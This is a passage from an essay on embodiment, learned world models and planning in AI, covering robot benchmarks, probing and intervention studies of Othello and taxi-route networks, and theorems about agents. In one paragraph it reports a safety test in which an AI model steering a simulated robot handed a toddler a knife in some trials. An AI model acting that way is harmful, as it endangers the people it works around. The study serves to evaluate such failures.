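Robert Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with networks for recognising objects in photographs. The researchers made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually went by the shape and called it a cat, while the networks usually went by the texture and called it an elephant. The networks could also identify ordinary pictures of cats and elephants, but a real cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so nobody could have told from a high score on ordinary photographs which of the two a network was using.

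By the standard of Dreyfus and Dreyfus, these networks had learned a category that nobody meant to teach them and generalised well from it. More photographs of the same sort would not have exposed the difference between that category and the intended one, because somebody had to think of testing a cat with elephant skin. The same ambiguity affects what a trained agent pursues. The maze-running agent, for example, might have learned to head for red things instead of doors.

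Larger and more varied training sets reduce the problem, because a category that only happens to match ours has to keep matching it in more cases. The remaining differences tend to occur where training data is thin. The Chinese news article *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (新智元, October 2026) describes an example from a test of language models that control simulated robots. One model correctly recognised a cooking pot in the camera image but gripped it very awkwardly. When the testers added a hint to hold it by the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both arms.

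For most people, seeing a pot includes seeing where to hold it. The model's category was good enough for naming pots but not for lifting them, which is the kind of difference Dreyfus expected between us and a network without hands. However, one sentence of text fixed this. Dreyfus would have predicted that the network needed a body like ours, but the repaired argument implies that it only needed someone with hands to tell it about the handles.

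### Moving first or reasoning first

Brooks drew a different lesson from bodies, that engineers should work on movement and perception before reasoning. In "Intelligence Without Representation" he pointed out that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on animals that move around and sense their surroundings, while writing and expert knowledge are at most a few thousand years old. He inferred that language, problem-solving and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move and perceive well, so his laboratory began with robots that had roughly the abilities of insects.

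The roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar argument in 1988 to explain why computers can fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but can hardly be made to perceive and move as well as a one-year-old. This puzzle is now called Moravec's paradox. He thought that natural selection has had the longest time to refine our oldest skills, such as perception and movement, and that we underestimate how difficult they are because we use them without conscious effort.

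Moravec and Brooks agreed that moving and perceiving are the hard part of AI. Brooks also thought AI would reach its other abilities through them, but AI systems were proving long-open theorems before any of them could do the laundry.

The washing is one of ten tasks in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test published on 25 November by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Each language model writes and runs code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. It gets five practice attempts at each task, from which it may keep only its notes and code. It then gets ten scored attempts, in which the room, lighting, layout and task details all change.

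GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Thirty of Astra's successes came from three tasks that it never failed: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But together the models loaded a dish into a dishwasher in only five of 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

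Moravec would have expected the dishes and the laundry to be difficult, and perhaps the piano and the abacus to be easy, since working out the answer is a large part of those last two tasks. He would not have expected walking to be among the easiest, because it is a much older skill than arithmetic. Fitting parts on a conveyor also depends on perception and manual control, yet Astra did it perfectly. The age of a skill seems to be only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a machine.

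The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers have chosen to work on, and doesn't predict which will be hard. Another explanation is the supply of training data. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) note in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that robots have no equivalent of the internet text that language models learn from. People write out proofs and programs in full, but they rarely describe how their fingers deal with a wet plate. This difference in data would explain much of the order in which AI gained abilities, without any appeal to evolution, and it is consistent with the repaired version of Dreyfus's argument.

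Brooks's inference was mistaken as advice about where to begin, but it could still be right, since nobody has first built a machine that moves and perceives as well as an animal and then checked whether reasoning is easy to add. Robots' ability to move and perceive now seems to depend partly on reasoning. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), based on the company's own index of robot benchmarks, reports that general language models hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots. On five benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

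The test with the cooking pot, about a month earlier, was less favourable to the language models. According to 新智元, they beat a specialised robot system at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to it at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. They also did worse when the testers blurred or partly covered the camera's view. The two reports may differ because the later one used newer models or different tasks, so it would be rash to conclude that the specialised systems are obsolete.

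### The same situation in words and in a room

Bhamidipaty's team tested more directly whether a model that understands a written description of a situation also understands the situation when it has to act in it. They tested five recent Claude models on six everyday situations. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when responding to text descriptions, but they often failed to understand what was around them when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5, for instance, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

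The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but the contrast between text and robot is still informative. In a written scenario that mentions a toddler and a knife, the two things that matter have already been picked out and put side by side, whereas in the simulated room the model has to pick them out of everything the camera shows. People, having bodies, have been doing this since infancy. The contrast is the best recent evidence for Dreyfus's view that seeing what matters is a skill in its own right, although it doesn't show that a model would need a body like ours to acquire it.

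Robots trained for a job suggest that this requirement can't be very strict. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and instructions and controls a robot's movements. The journalist 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, the model controlled the arms and hands of Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them in the right containers, succeeding 96 per cent of the time.

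This was a proof of concept on a narrow job, picking brackets, and DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials it ran or how long they took. But 宋 quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of extra training markedly improved the model's performance, and that performance dropped little when the robot moved to the real production line. If he is right, the model learned something from practice that it hadn't learned from its earlier training. That supports Brooks's modest reason for wanting a body, that a machine has to deal with real sensors and real accidents, but it doesn't support the idea that the machine must also get hungry or fear injury.

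### The body that nobody would build

By 2007 Dreyfus no longer insisted on a robot and thought that a computer might learn to act intelligently in our world if its program contained a detailed model of a human body, including how people move, what they want and what pleases or hurts them, as well as the culture they grew up in. He considered this hopeless in practice, writing that supercomputers with detailed models of human bodies and brains might appeal to the imagination of a futurist like Ray Kurzweil but "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

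Taken literally, the forecast has been correct so far, since none of the systems discussed here contains such a model. But Dreyfus used it to argue that machines would not learn to act intelligently in our world, and they have begun to do that without such a model. He wrote that the computer would need "a detailed description of our body and motivations". He seems to have imagined engineers compiling this description from scratch, as Lenat's staff compiled common sense for Cyc. A scattered and incomplete version already existed in novels, medical advice, recipes, complaints and repair manuals, and language models learned from these.

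Dreyfus could still say that such a model has only read about pain, and that nothing is significant *for* it. That may be true, but it bears on whether a system without needs can have purposes of its own, not on whether it can learn to group things as we do. His argument against such learning now applies mainly to manual skills that people seldom put into words, and systems have sometimes learned even these from a written hint or a few weeks of practice.

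## World models in trained networks

Brooks did not expect trained networks to develop the representations he had left out of his robots. In "Intelligence Without Representation" he wrote that connectionists seemed to hope representations would arise in their networks by themselves, and added, "We harbor no such hopes", because he thought representations were unnecessary and appeared only in the mind of an observer.

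Researchers can now check whether a trained network contains a world model, because they can record and change its internal activity while it runs. Even one such network would refute Brooks's expectation that training would not produce world models, but it would not refute claim 2, that intelligent action needs no central model of the world.

### Probing and intervention

To find out whether a network's activity contains a certain piece of information, researchers train a probe, which is a small, separate classifier. They run the network on many inputs and record the numbers that its hidden units produce. They label each recording with a fact about the situation, such as what is on a particular square of a game board, and train the probe to predict the label from the recording. The simplest kind is a linear probe. If $x$ is the list of recorded numbers, it calculates

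$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx),$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights $W$ and leaves the network alone.

A probe that succeeds on new recordings shows that they contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A probe could pass this test on the cleaning robot's motor current, although no part of the robot uses the information in that current. A powerful probe might also compute the information itself. If the recordings preserve the moves of a game, for example, the probe could learn to work out the board from them. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and compare the results.

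Intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researchers change the activity partway through a calculation to switch the probe's reading from, say, a white disc to a black one, then let the network finish. If later parts of the network rely on that activity for the disc's colour, the output should change to fit a black disc. Otherwise it should stay the same or turn into nonsense.

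### A network trained on Othello moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on a network that predicts moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, and whether it is legal can depend on distant discs.

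Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Its input was lists of moves, with a separate token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. It was given no board, no rules and no information that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that began with one specific opening move, out of four possible. On games it had not been trained on, that copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

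Linear probes for the colour of each square were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with one extra layer had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, while the same probes on a random network stayed at about 26 per cent. The extra layer therefore couldn't have worked out the board without using what the network had learned.

For the interventions, the team used the arithmetic of back-propagation, but adjusted the network's activity instead of its weights:

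$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}.$$

Here $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They changed one square at a time, and repeated the change in every layer from the middle of the network upward, because later layers otherwise drew on the unaltered activity. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Across 1,000 test cases, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

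In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are more informative because no record of a legal game contains the right continuation for an impossible board, so the network couldn't have learned the answers by associating them with particular lists of moves.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported a much simpler way to change the board. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The players alternate, so "black" means "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, which would explain why linear probes for colour had failed. Linear probes worked with the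 new labels. To change a square, the researchers only had to add a fixed list of numbers standing for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the network's activity.

This resembles the deictic representations in Pengi, which identified a bee by its relation to the penguin instead of giving it a permanent name. Agre and Chapman chose that format by hand, while the Othello network developed something similar through training. Agre seems to have been right that the format is a good one, and Brooks seems to have been wrong that nothing like it would arise by itself.

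Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, repeated the experiment with smaller networks. A probe could read the board from a network with only one layer, but changing the board there did not change the predicted moves to match, as it did in a network with four layers. The one-layer network therefore has only an implicit representation of the board, like the motor current, whereas the four-layer network has a representation in the full sense, a difference that a probe alone would have missed.

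A record of the current board, like Shakey's list of statements, is only half a world model by the definition used here. But the network isn't given the board, so it also has to work out how each move changes the discs. It demonstrably does this for moves already made. Whether networks also do it for possible future moves is a question about planning.

Some networks are trained to be world models. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applied probes and interventions to two learned simulators of the video games Breakout and Pong, and found that the simulators use their representations of the game's state. This doesn't test Brooks's expectation, because the developers deliberately trained these networks to model the games.

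### Good directions from a bad map

A network can get nearly every prediction right without tracking the situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which each column holds 1,000 discs and play continues until all are full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

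They therefore devised harder tests and applied them to networks trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". The training data did not include the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points, a second from shortest routes varied slightly to mimic the effect of traffic, and a third from random wandering.

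All three networks did very well by ordinary standards. Almost every turn they predicted was possible, and probes recovered the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. For new pairs of points, 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

One of the harder tests compares two taxis that reached the same corner by different routes and are bound for the same place. They have the same choices from there, so a network that tracks position should allow the same continuations for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on varied routes 0.05 and the one trained on wandering 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the third network's directions. On this map, streets labelled north-west ran east and roads had to cross over one another. When they added random errors to correct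 directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so scattered mistakes could not explain these faults.

The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of each network's turns with other legal ones. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid journeys by the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, it fell to 8 per cent. The network trained on wandering still completed 74 per cent of its journeys when three quarters of its turns were replaced at random.

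They found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games passed the new tests, but one trained on championship games mostly failed them, and failed immediately when the researchers replaced some of its moves. Language models did poorly too. GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles in a set, but scored 0.21 on a test of whether it allowed the same continuations after equivalent sets of clues. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this score is weak evidence about the best current ones.

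According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan reported in 2025 that a network could predict planetary motion very accurately, but nothing corresponding to gravitational force appeared inside it, even after training on 20 billion tokens. Similarly, Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. A network that continues ellipses has a world model in the sense used here, because it predicts how the planets will move. But the model is shallow and could easily fail where the ellipses don't apply, such as when two heavy planets pass close to each other.

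### The map inside the taxi network

Vafa and colleagues judged the networks mainly by the directions they gave. Wrong directions can come from a bad map, but a network with a good map can also give them if it is wrong about its location. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internals of the network trained on random walks and found that it had a good map.

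The researchers identified a characteristic pattern of activity for each intersection, and could use these patterns to determine the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They then "teleported" the taxi by changing the network's activity. Each test used two intersections that were one move from the same destination, but in different directions. After the taxi arrived at the first, the researchers subtracted that intersection's pattern and added the second's. In 93 per cent of 200 test cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the second intersection. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it only 8 per cent of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections.

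They also tested the streets by inserting the pattern for one intersection, giving the network a move, and checking which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77 per cent of the streets tested and in the top five for 93 per cent. This comes closer to a complete world model than a reading of the current position does, because it concerns where a move leads.

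Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad directions to overlap between the network's patterns for different intersections. The patterns overlap because the network has to fit about 4,500 of them into lists of 1,600 numbers. Normally the pattern for the true position is by far the strongest. Late in a long journey, with the destination still far off, that pattern weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become the strongest. The network then produces a turn that is legal at that other intersection but perhaps not where the taxi is. Long journeys were rare in training, where a typical destination was nine moves away, but common in the test that produced the tangled map, where the typical distance was 32.

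If this explanation is correct, strengthening the pattern for the true position should help, and it did. Journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, so about two thirds of the faulty journeys disappeared. Success with detours improved less, from 63 to 72 per cent, and the score on the test with two taxis at one corner rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The network losing track of its position therefore explains much of what looked like a bad map, but strengthening one pattern left many errors uncorrected.

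Intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns, so if the network confuses two of them, the next turn is often still legal. Beckmann's team also followed a smaller network through its training on random wandering. It became good at identifying which turns a place allows before it could reliably tell individual places apart. Enactivists should welcome this result, since it suggests that such a map develops out of what a taxi can do at each corner. But the finished map is still a set of inner states that stand for places, and the network uses them that way.

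Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds for the other two networks. Beckmann's team could read only 13 per cent of intersections with 90 per cent accuracy in the network trained on shortest routes, and only 17 per cent in the one trained on varied routes. But both networks had what the team calls a goal compass, activity that encodes the direction of the destination and steers the taxi towards it.

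The shortest-route network is the best evidence in these experiments *for* claim 2. It gave perfect directions 97 times out of 100 using a sense of direction, many local habits and a very poor map, which is similar to the designs Brooks favoured. As one would expect of a system without a good map, a single unexpected turn often made it fail to reach the destination.

### What an agent's bets reveal

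These results all concern particular networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tried to settle whether agents in general have world models. They prove a theorem against the view, which they trace to Brooks, that intelligent behaviour can do without a learned model. According to the theorem, if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

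The theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. The agent receives a goal along with its observations and always responds in the same way to the same input. A goal is a series of steps, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such series. The number of steps is the goal's depth, $n$. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving any goal of depth up to $n$ is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, it must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 80 per cent of the time.

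Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door, which opens on 70 per cent of pushes. We want to find out this figure by watching the robot, without looking inside it. We give it an either-or goal:

- *either* press the green button first, then push the door ten times in all and have it open at most $k$ times;
- *or* press the red button first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

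The robot can't change how sticky the door is, so the number of openings in ten tries, $X$, follows a binomial distribution. The robot's only real decision is which button to press. Green succeeds with probability $\Pr(X \le k)$ and red with probability $\Pr(X > k)$.

If $k$ is 6, green succeeds 35 per cent of the time and red 65 per cent, so a good robot presses red. If $k$ is 7, green succeeds 62 per cent of the time and red 38 per cent, so it presses green. We set the goal once for every $k$ from 0 to 10 and find that the robot switches from red to green at 7. Dividing 7 by the number of pushes, 10, gives the correct estimate of $7/10$.

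A less reliable robot can make the worse bet. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, it may press green whenever $\Pr(X \le k)$ is at least 0.9 times $\Pr(X > k)$, and the same applies to red. In this example the two probabilities are never close enough for that to matter. When they are closer, the robot may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

By repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible result, an observer can fill in a complete table of what each action does. If $P$ is the true probability of some result and $\hat P$ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

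$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Take a door that opens half the time, so $P = 0.5$, and a failure rate of 10 per cent. At depth 2 the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.75,$$

which is worthless, because no estimate between 0 and 1 can be more than 0.5 away from the truth. Each push counts as two steps, the push and its result, and pressing the button is one more. Five pushes therefore make a goal of depth 11, for which the bound is 0.24. Fifty pushes make a goal of depth 101, for which it is 0.07. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point, the robot would have to cope with goals of more than 5,500 steps.

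These guarantees cover the worst case. In a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the team recovered the probabilities with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The estimates improved as the agents became capable of longer goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern the immediate result of its next action. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If a robot pushes a door because pushing works better than pulling, it will push whether that works nine times in ten or six times in ten, so an observer can't infer the probability from its choices.

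The theorem applies to agents that accept many different goals and reliably achieve long ones. It doesn't apply to Herbert either, since that robot had one job and took no instructions, and it doesn't conflict with the other things Brooks's laboratory achieved with simple machines. Nobody has shown that a language-model agent meets the theorem's condition in an environment as open as a company's computer system, though an agent that finishes a day's programming clearly handles long goals.

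In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes two of the assumptions. The proof still works if the agent acts partly at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. It also works if the agent can't always see which state it is in, which has the strange consequence that an observer can extract the probabilities from the agent's choices even in a world where all states look the same to the agent.

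Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The agent only has to calculate the first bet correctly. After the first action, moving at random is as good as anything else, because there is no time limit and the agent will reach the door eventually. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes suspects that the result might also fail if speed counted.

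This makes the theorem look less surprising than the paper's title suggests. Giving an agent an either-or goal is close to asking it a question about a probability, and an agent that answers all such questions correctly must contain the answers in some form. The theorem's main contribution is to show that we can ask these questions using a modest set of ordinary-looking tasks.

### Whose model is it?

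An anti-representationalist can accept the theorem and deny that it shows anything about how the agent works. We chose the goals, recorded the button presses and did the division, so the table of probabilities is our work and need not exist inside the agent. We could extract the same table from a robot that never predicts anything and only follows a gigantic list, prepared by someone else, of which button to press for each goal. Similarly, an observer of Watt's governor can calculate the engine's exact speed, but the valve uses only the angle of the arms.

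This reply is correct about what the theorem proves. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, "not its specific use". But the robot with the list is not very practical. Even 20 states and 5 actions give 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, each with its own series of either-or goals, and a real building would have far more. A network too small to store the list has to get its answers from something more compact. That is a good reason to look for a model the network uses, but it doesn't prove there is one.

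Interventions can supply the missing evidence for individual networks. In a footnote, Richens and colleagues worry that using them this way may be circular. They argue that expecting an agent to behave sensibly after its inner state is changed comes close to assuming that it has a world model. But researchers can run these experiments without assuming a sensible response, and they may not find one. They didn't find one in the one-layer Othello network, so the positive results for larger networks are informative.

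Saying that the Othello network's activity "stands for" a disc explains something that its equations leave obscure. Someone who sided with van Gelder and Chemero could still object that the network is only arithmetic and that the label adds nothing to the equations. That was a fair objection for the governor, since two equations describe it completely and a reader can follow both. The Othello network's equations are also complete, but nobody can tell from them which moves it will predict on an impossible board. Li and colleagues could tell because they knew which activity stood for which square.

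Brooks was wrong about what training would produce. Networks have developed internal maps and boards that nobody designed into them, and they use them. His more careful statements hold up better. Conclusion C was about very simple levels of intelligence, and this evidence doesn't bear on it. Hypothesis H was that representation is the wrong unit to work with when *building* the bulkiest parts of an intelligent system. That has turned out to be fairly good advice for engineers, since the people who built these networks worked with data, layers and a loss, and the representations formed during training.

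It is less clear how central the models are. Several mechanisms in the taxi network use the same map, one to keep track of the taxi and another to pick out legal turns, so the map is something like the grid that all of a cleaning robot's routines use. But Beckmann and colleagues warn against looking for a single, self-contained world model in one layer. They prefer the term "world modeling", meaning a set of abilities that develop at different times and can fail separately. Brooks had allowed for "partial models of the world", and the taxi network could be described as a large collection of them.

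The evidence is also much better for toy worlds than for the real one. Othello and the streets of Manhattan have a fixed list of states and exact rules, so researchers know what to look for. They have no agreed list of what a large language model's world model would contain, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use the term for almost anything from video generators to policies. Zhu thinks it plausible that language models pick up implicit knowledge of how the world works, because text is full of actions and their consequences. But in work published this year and cited by Beckmann and colleagues, Lepori and colleagues found that language models can form a representation from their prompt and then fail to use it, so finding information inside a model is not by itself evidence that the model acts on it.

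### Learning by exploring

The enactive view still has defenders in AI, including Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) argue that no internal model can capture the "inexhaustible richness" of the world, so an agent has to stay in constant contact with it and keep adjusting. They repeat Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model, and count Pengi among their forerunners. They argue that most AI research, including work on language models, neglects the fact that people and animals perceive by acting. They see reinforcement learning as closer to the enactive view because the agent gathers its own data by trying things, but warn that it still lacks much of what enactivists mean by experience.

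One of their examples, taken from Goddu and colleagues, is a system that has learned to predict traffic lights. It correctly continues the sequence of green, yellow and red. But if the light breaks or somebody has to stop the traffic, the system has no other knowledge to use, because it has only learned what usually comes next.

Rafiee and Sutton include learned world models among the techniques that connect perception with action, and they approve of agents that keep refining a model of what their own actions do. But they reject the idea that a model could be complete enough to replace the world. Richens and colleagues would probably agree, since they expect agents to need to keep learning in environments too open to model in advance. On this point, the 2026 version of the enactive view is much easier to defend than the version Brooks's readers took from him, and the Othello and taxi experiments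 don't contradict it.

Those experiments bear on whether a learner has to act for itself. The taxi network trained on shortest routes fits the traffic-light example very well, since it continued a familiar pattern and failed when the pattern broke. But the network that learned the map never drove anywhere either. It was trained on records of aimless wandering, just as the better Othello network was trained on records of random play. Both sets of records included bad moves as well as good ones.

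The networks trained on random routes and games also had more data, which complicates the comparison. The wandering network learned from 91 million journeys and the shortest-route network from 2.9 million. In Othello, it was 20 million games against about 140,000. Quantity is probably not the whole explanation, because the network trained on varied shortest routes had 31 million journeys and coped no better with detours than the one that had 2.9 million. It seems to matter more that the training data show what happens when somebody, or some random process, leaves the best route. As with bodies, the learner can apparently learn a lot from someone else's experience.

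## Planning

A network can have a good map without using it to plan. The taxi network that learned Manhattan from random journeys tracks where each turn leads, but planning also requires comparing routes before setting off. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't establish that agents plan either, because it concerns whether an agent has a model, not how the agent uses it. According to part of claim 3, intelligent action doesn't need plans, which means it doesn't need this kind of comparison.

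*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable test for planning. An agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions (plans), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

Suppose a woman who always drives home over a bridge hears at lunch that the bridge is closed. If she works out that the tunnel will be quicker than the ring road and takes the tunnel, she has planned. If she drives to the bridge as usual, she is acting out of habit. Braking sharply when she sees the barrier is a quick reaction that doesn't require comparing routes. If she tells a colleague she should take the tunnel but then drives to the bridge, she has only recited a plan.

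Speed doesn't distinguish these cases, because she might compare the two routes in a fraction of a second. Her behaviour may not distinguish them either, because a driver who has met many closed bridges could take the tunnel out of habit whenever she hears that a bridge is closed. To find out whether a system plans, researchers usually have to look inside it.

### Plans that people consult

Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist whose work Agre drew on, worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she described people struggling with a photocopier that had a computerised help system. The system stored a plan for each copying job and treated whatever users did as a step in that plan. But it could detect only a few things, such as a button press or an open lid. If users misunderstood an instruction and happened to do something that fitted the plan, the system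 gave them the next instruction as if nothing had gone wrong.

Suchman's best-known example is a canoeist who studies some rapids from above and decides to keep left and then pass between two rocks. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to the current and may abandon the plan. Suchman still thought the plan was useful, because it helped the canoeist reach a good position from which to use their paddling skills.

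Agre and Chapman made a similar distinction in *What Are Plans For?* (1990), arguing that a plan is more like a message than a program. If a plan were a program, carrying it out would be mechanical, and whoever wrote it would have to foresee everything that matters. On their view, the person using a plan has to work out what it means in the situation at hand.

The critics can accept that people compare options before they act, but they deny that the resulting plan then controls each step. Even the robot Shakey didn't quite fit the picture of step-by-step control they were attacking, because it found a way round a blocked door.

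### The expert who sees what to do

Dreyfus went further, because he thought that experts mostly don't compare options at all. In his 2002 essay, Dreyfus describes five stages through which an adult learns a skill by instruction:

1. A *novice* follows rules about features that anyone can recognise. A learner driver changes gear at ten miles an hour, and a chess player counts the value of the pieces.
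2. An *advanced beginner* also recognises things that only examples can teach, such as the sound of a straining engine or a weakened king's side.
3. A *competent* performer notices too much to cope with, and so chooses a plan that determines what to attend to. A chess player who decides to attack the king can ignore some weaknesses in her own position.
4. A *proficient* performer sees immediately what needs doing but still has to work out how. A driver feels that he is going too fast for a wet bend, then decides whether to brake.
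5. An *expert* sees what to do and how to do it, and does it without calculating or comparing alternatives.

Plans are therefore useful mainly in the middle stages of learning a skill. They help learners who don't yet have a sense of what matters, and learners stop needing them as they gain that sense through experience. Dreyfus thought that an expert's brain learns to sort situations into finer and finer classes until each class calls for a single response. He cites an estimate that a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position.

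His main evidence is fast chess. Excellent players can choose a move in five to ten seconds without playing much worse, which seems to leave little time for analysis. The Dreyfus brothers also had Julio Kaplan, an international master, add numbers while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. This was an informal test of one player, but it suggests that strong chess doesn't depend on conscious calculation.

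Extra time still helps. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found in 2003 that grandmasters made more and larger mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones, so their skill at slow chess probably depends partly on calculation.

Dreyfus accepted that people deliberate, but wrote, "I only deliberate when coping is blocked". In *Representation and deliberate action*, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher notes that Dreyfus denied that there are representations even in brain processes. That denial is hardest to believe for deliberate action. The woman who chooses the tunnel at lunchtime is responding to a barrier she can't see and comparing roads she isn't on. Her surroundings can't prompt the right response, so something in her has to stand for the bridge and the tunnel. Her choice also doesn't fit Dreyfus's account of when people deliberate, because she hasn't started driving, so her driving can't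 have been blocked.

Dreyfus could reply that she can deliberate only because she already copes skilfully with roads, cars and colleagues. That may well be true, but even if planning depends on skill, it still requires representations.

### Chess in a single pass

Chess programs used to be the standard example of machine planning. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so a program that tries every line three moves deep must examine roughly $30^3 = 27{,}000$ positions. A trained network can play well without searching through every line.

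In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that a system can play strong chess without searching through sequences of future moves. They took positions from 10 million games and had Stockfish, a conventional chess program, score the available moves. Then they trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the scores. During a game, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and a simple program plays the move with the highest estimate. The system reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

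The network fits Dreyfus's account of expertise very well. It compares moves, but nobody built it to compare *sequences* of moves, and it does about as much calculation for a hard position as for an easy one. It has also learned from far more positions than any master. Its skill came partly from planning, because Stockfish searched ahead to produce the scores it learned from, but the skills of Dreyfus's experts also came partly from planning, which they relied on at the earlier stage he calls competence.

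When the network was winning so easily that many moves looked equally good, it could keep making moves without delivering checkmate, a weakness that a planner wouldn't have. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move in some of these positions.

A network that plays without a search program may still look ahead. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network from Leela Chess Zero, another strong program, on its own. They chose puzzles that a weaker network couldn't solve, because the answers were likely to depend on later moves. The network has a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly different position with a different best move, then copied the numbers for one square from that position into the original. If that square matters to the network's choice, this should make the correct move less probable.

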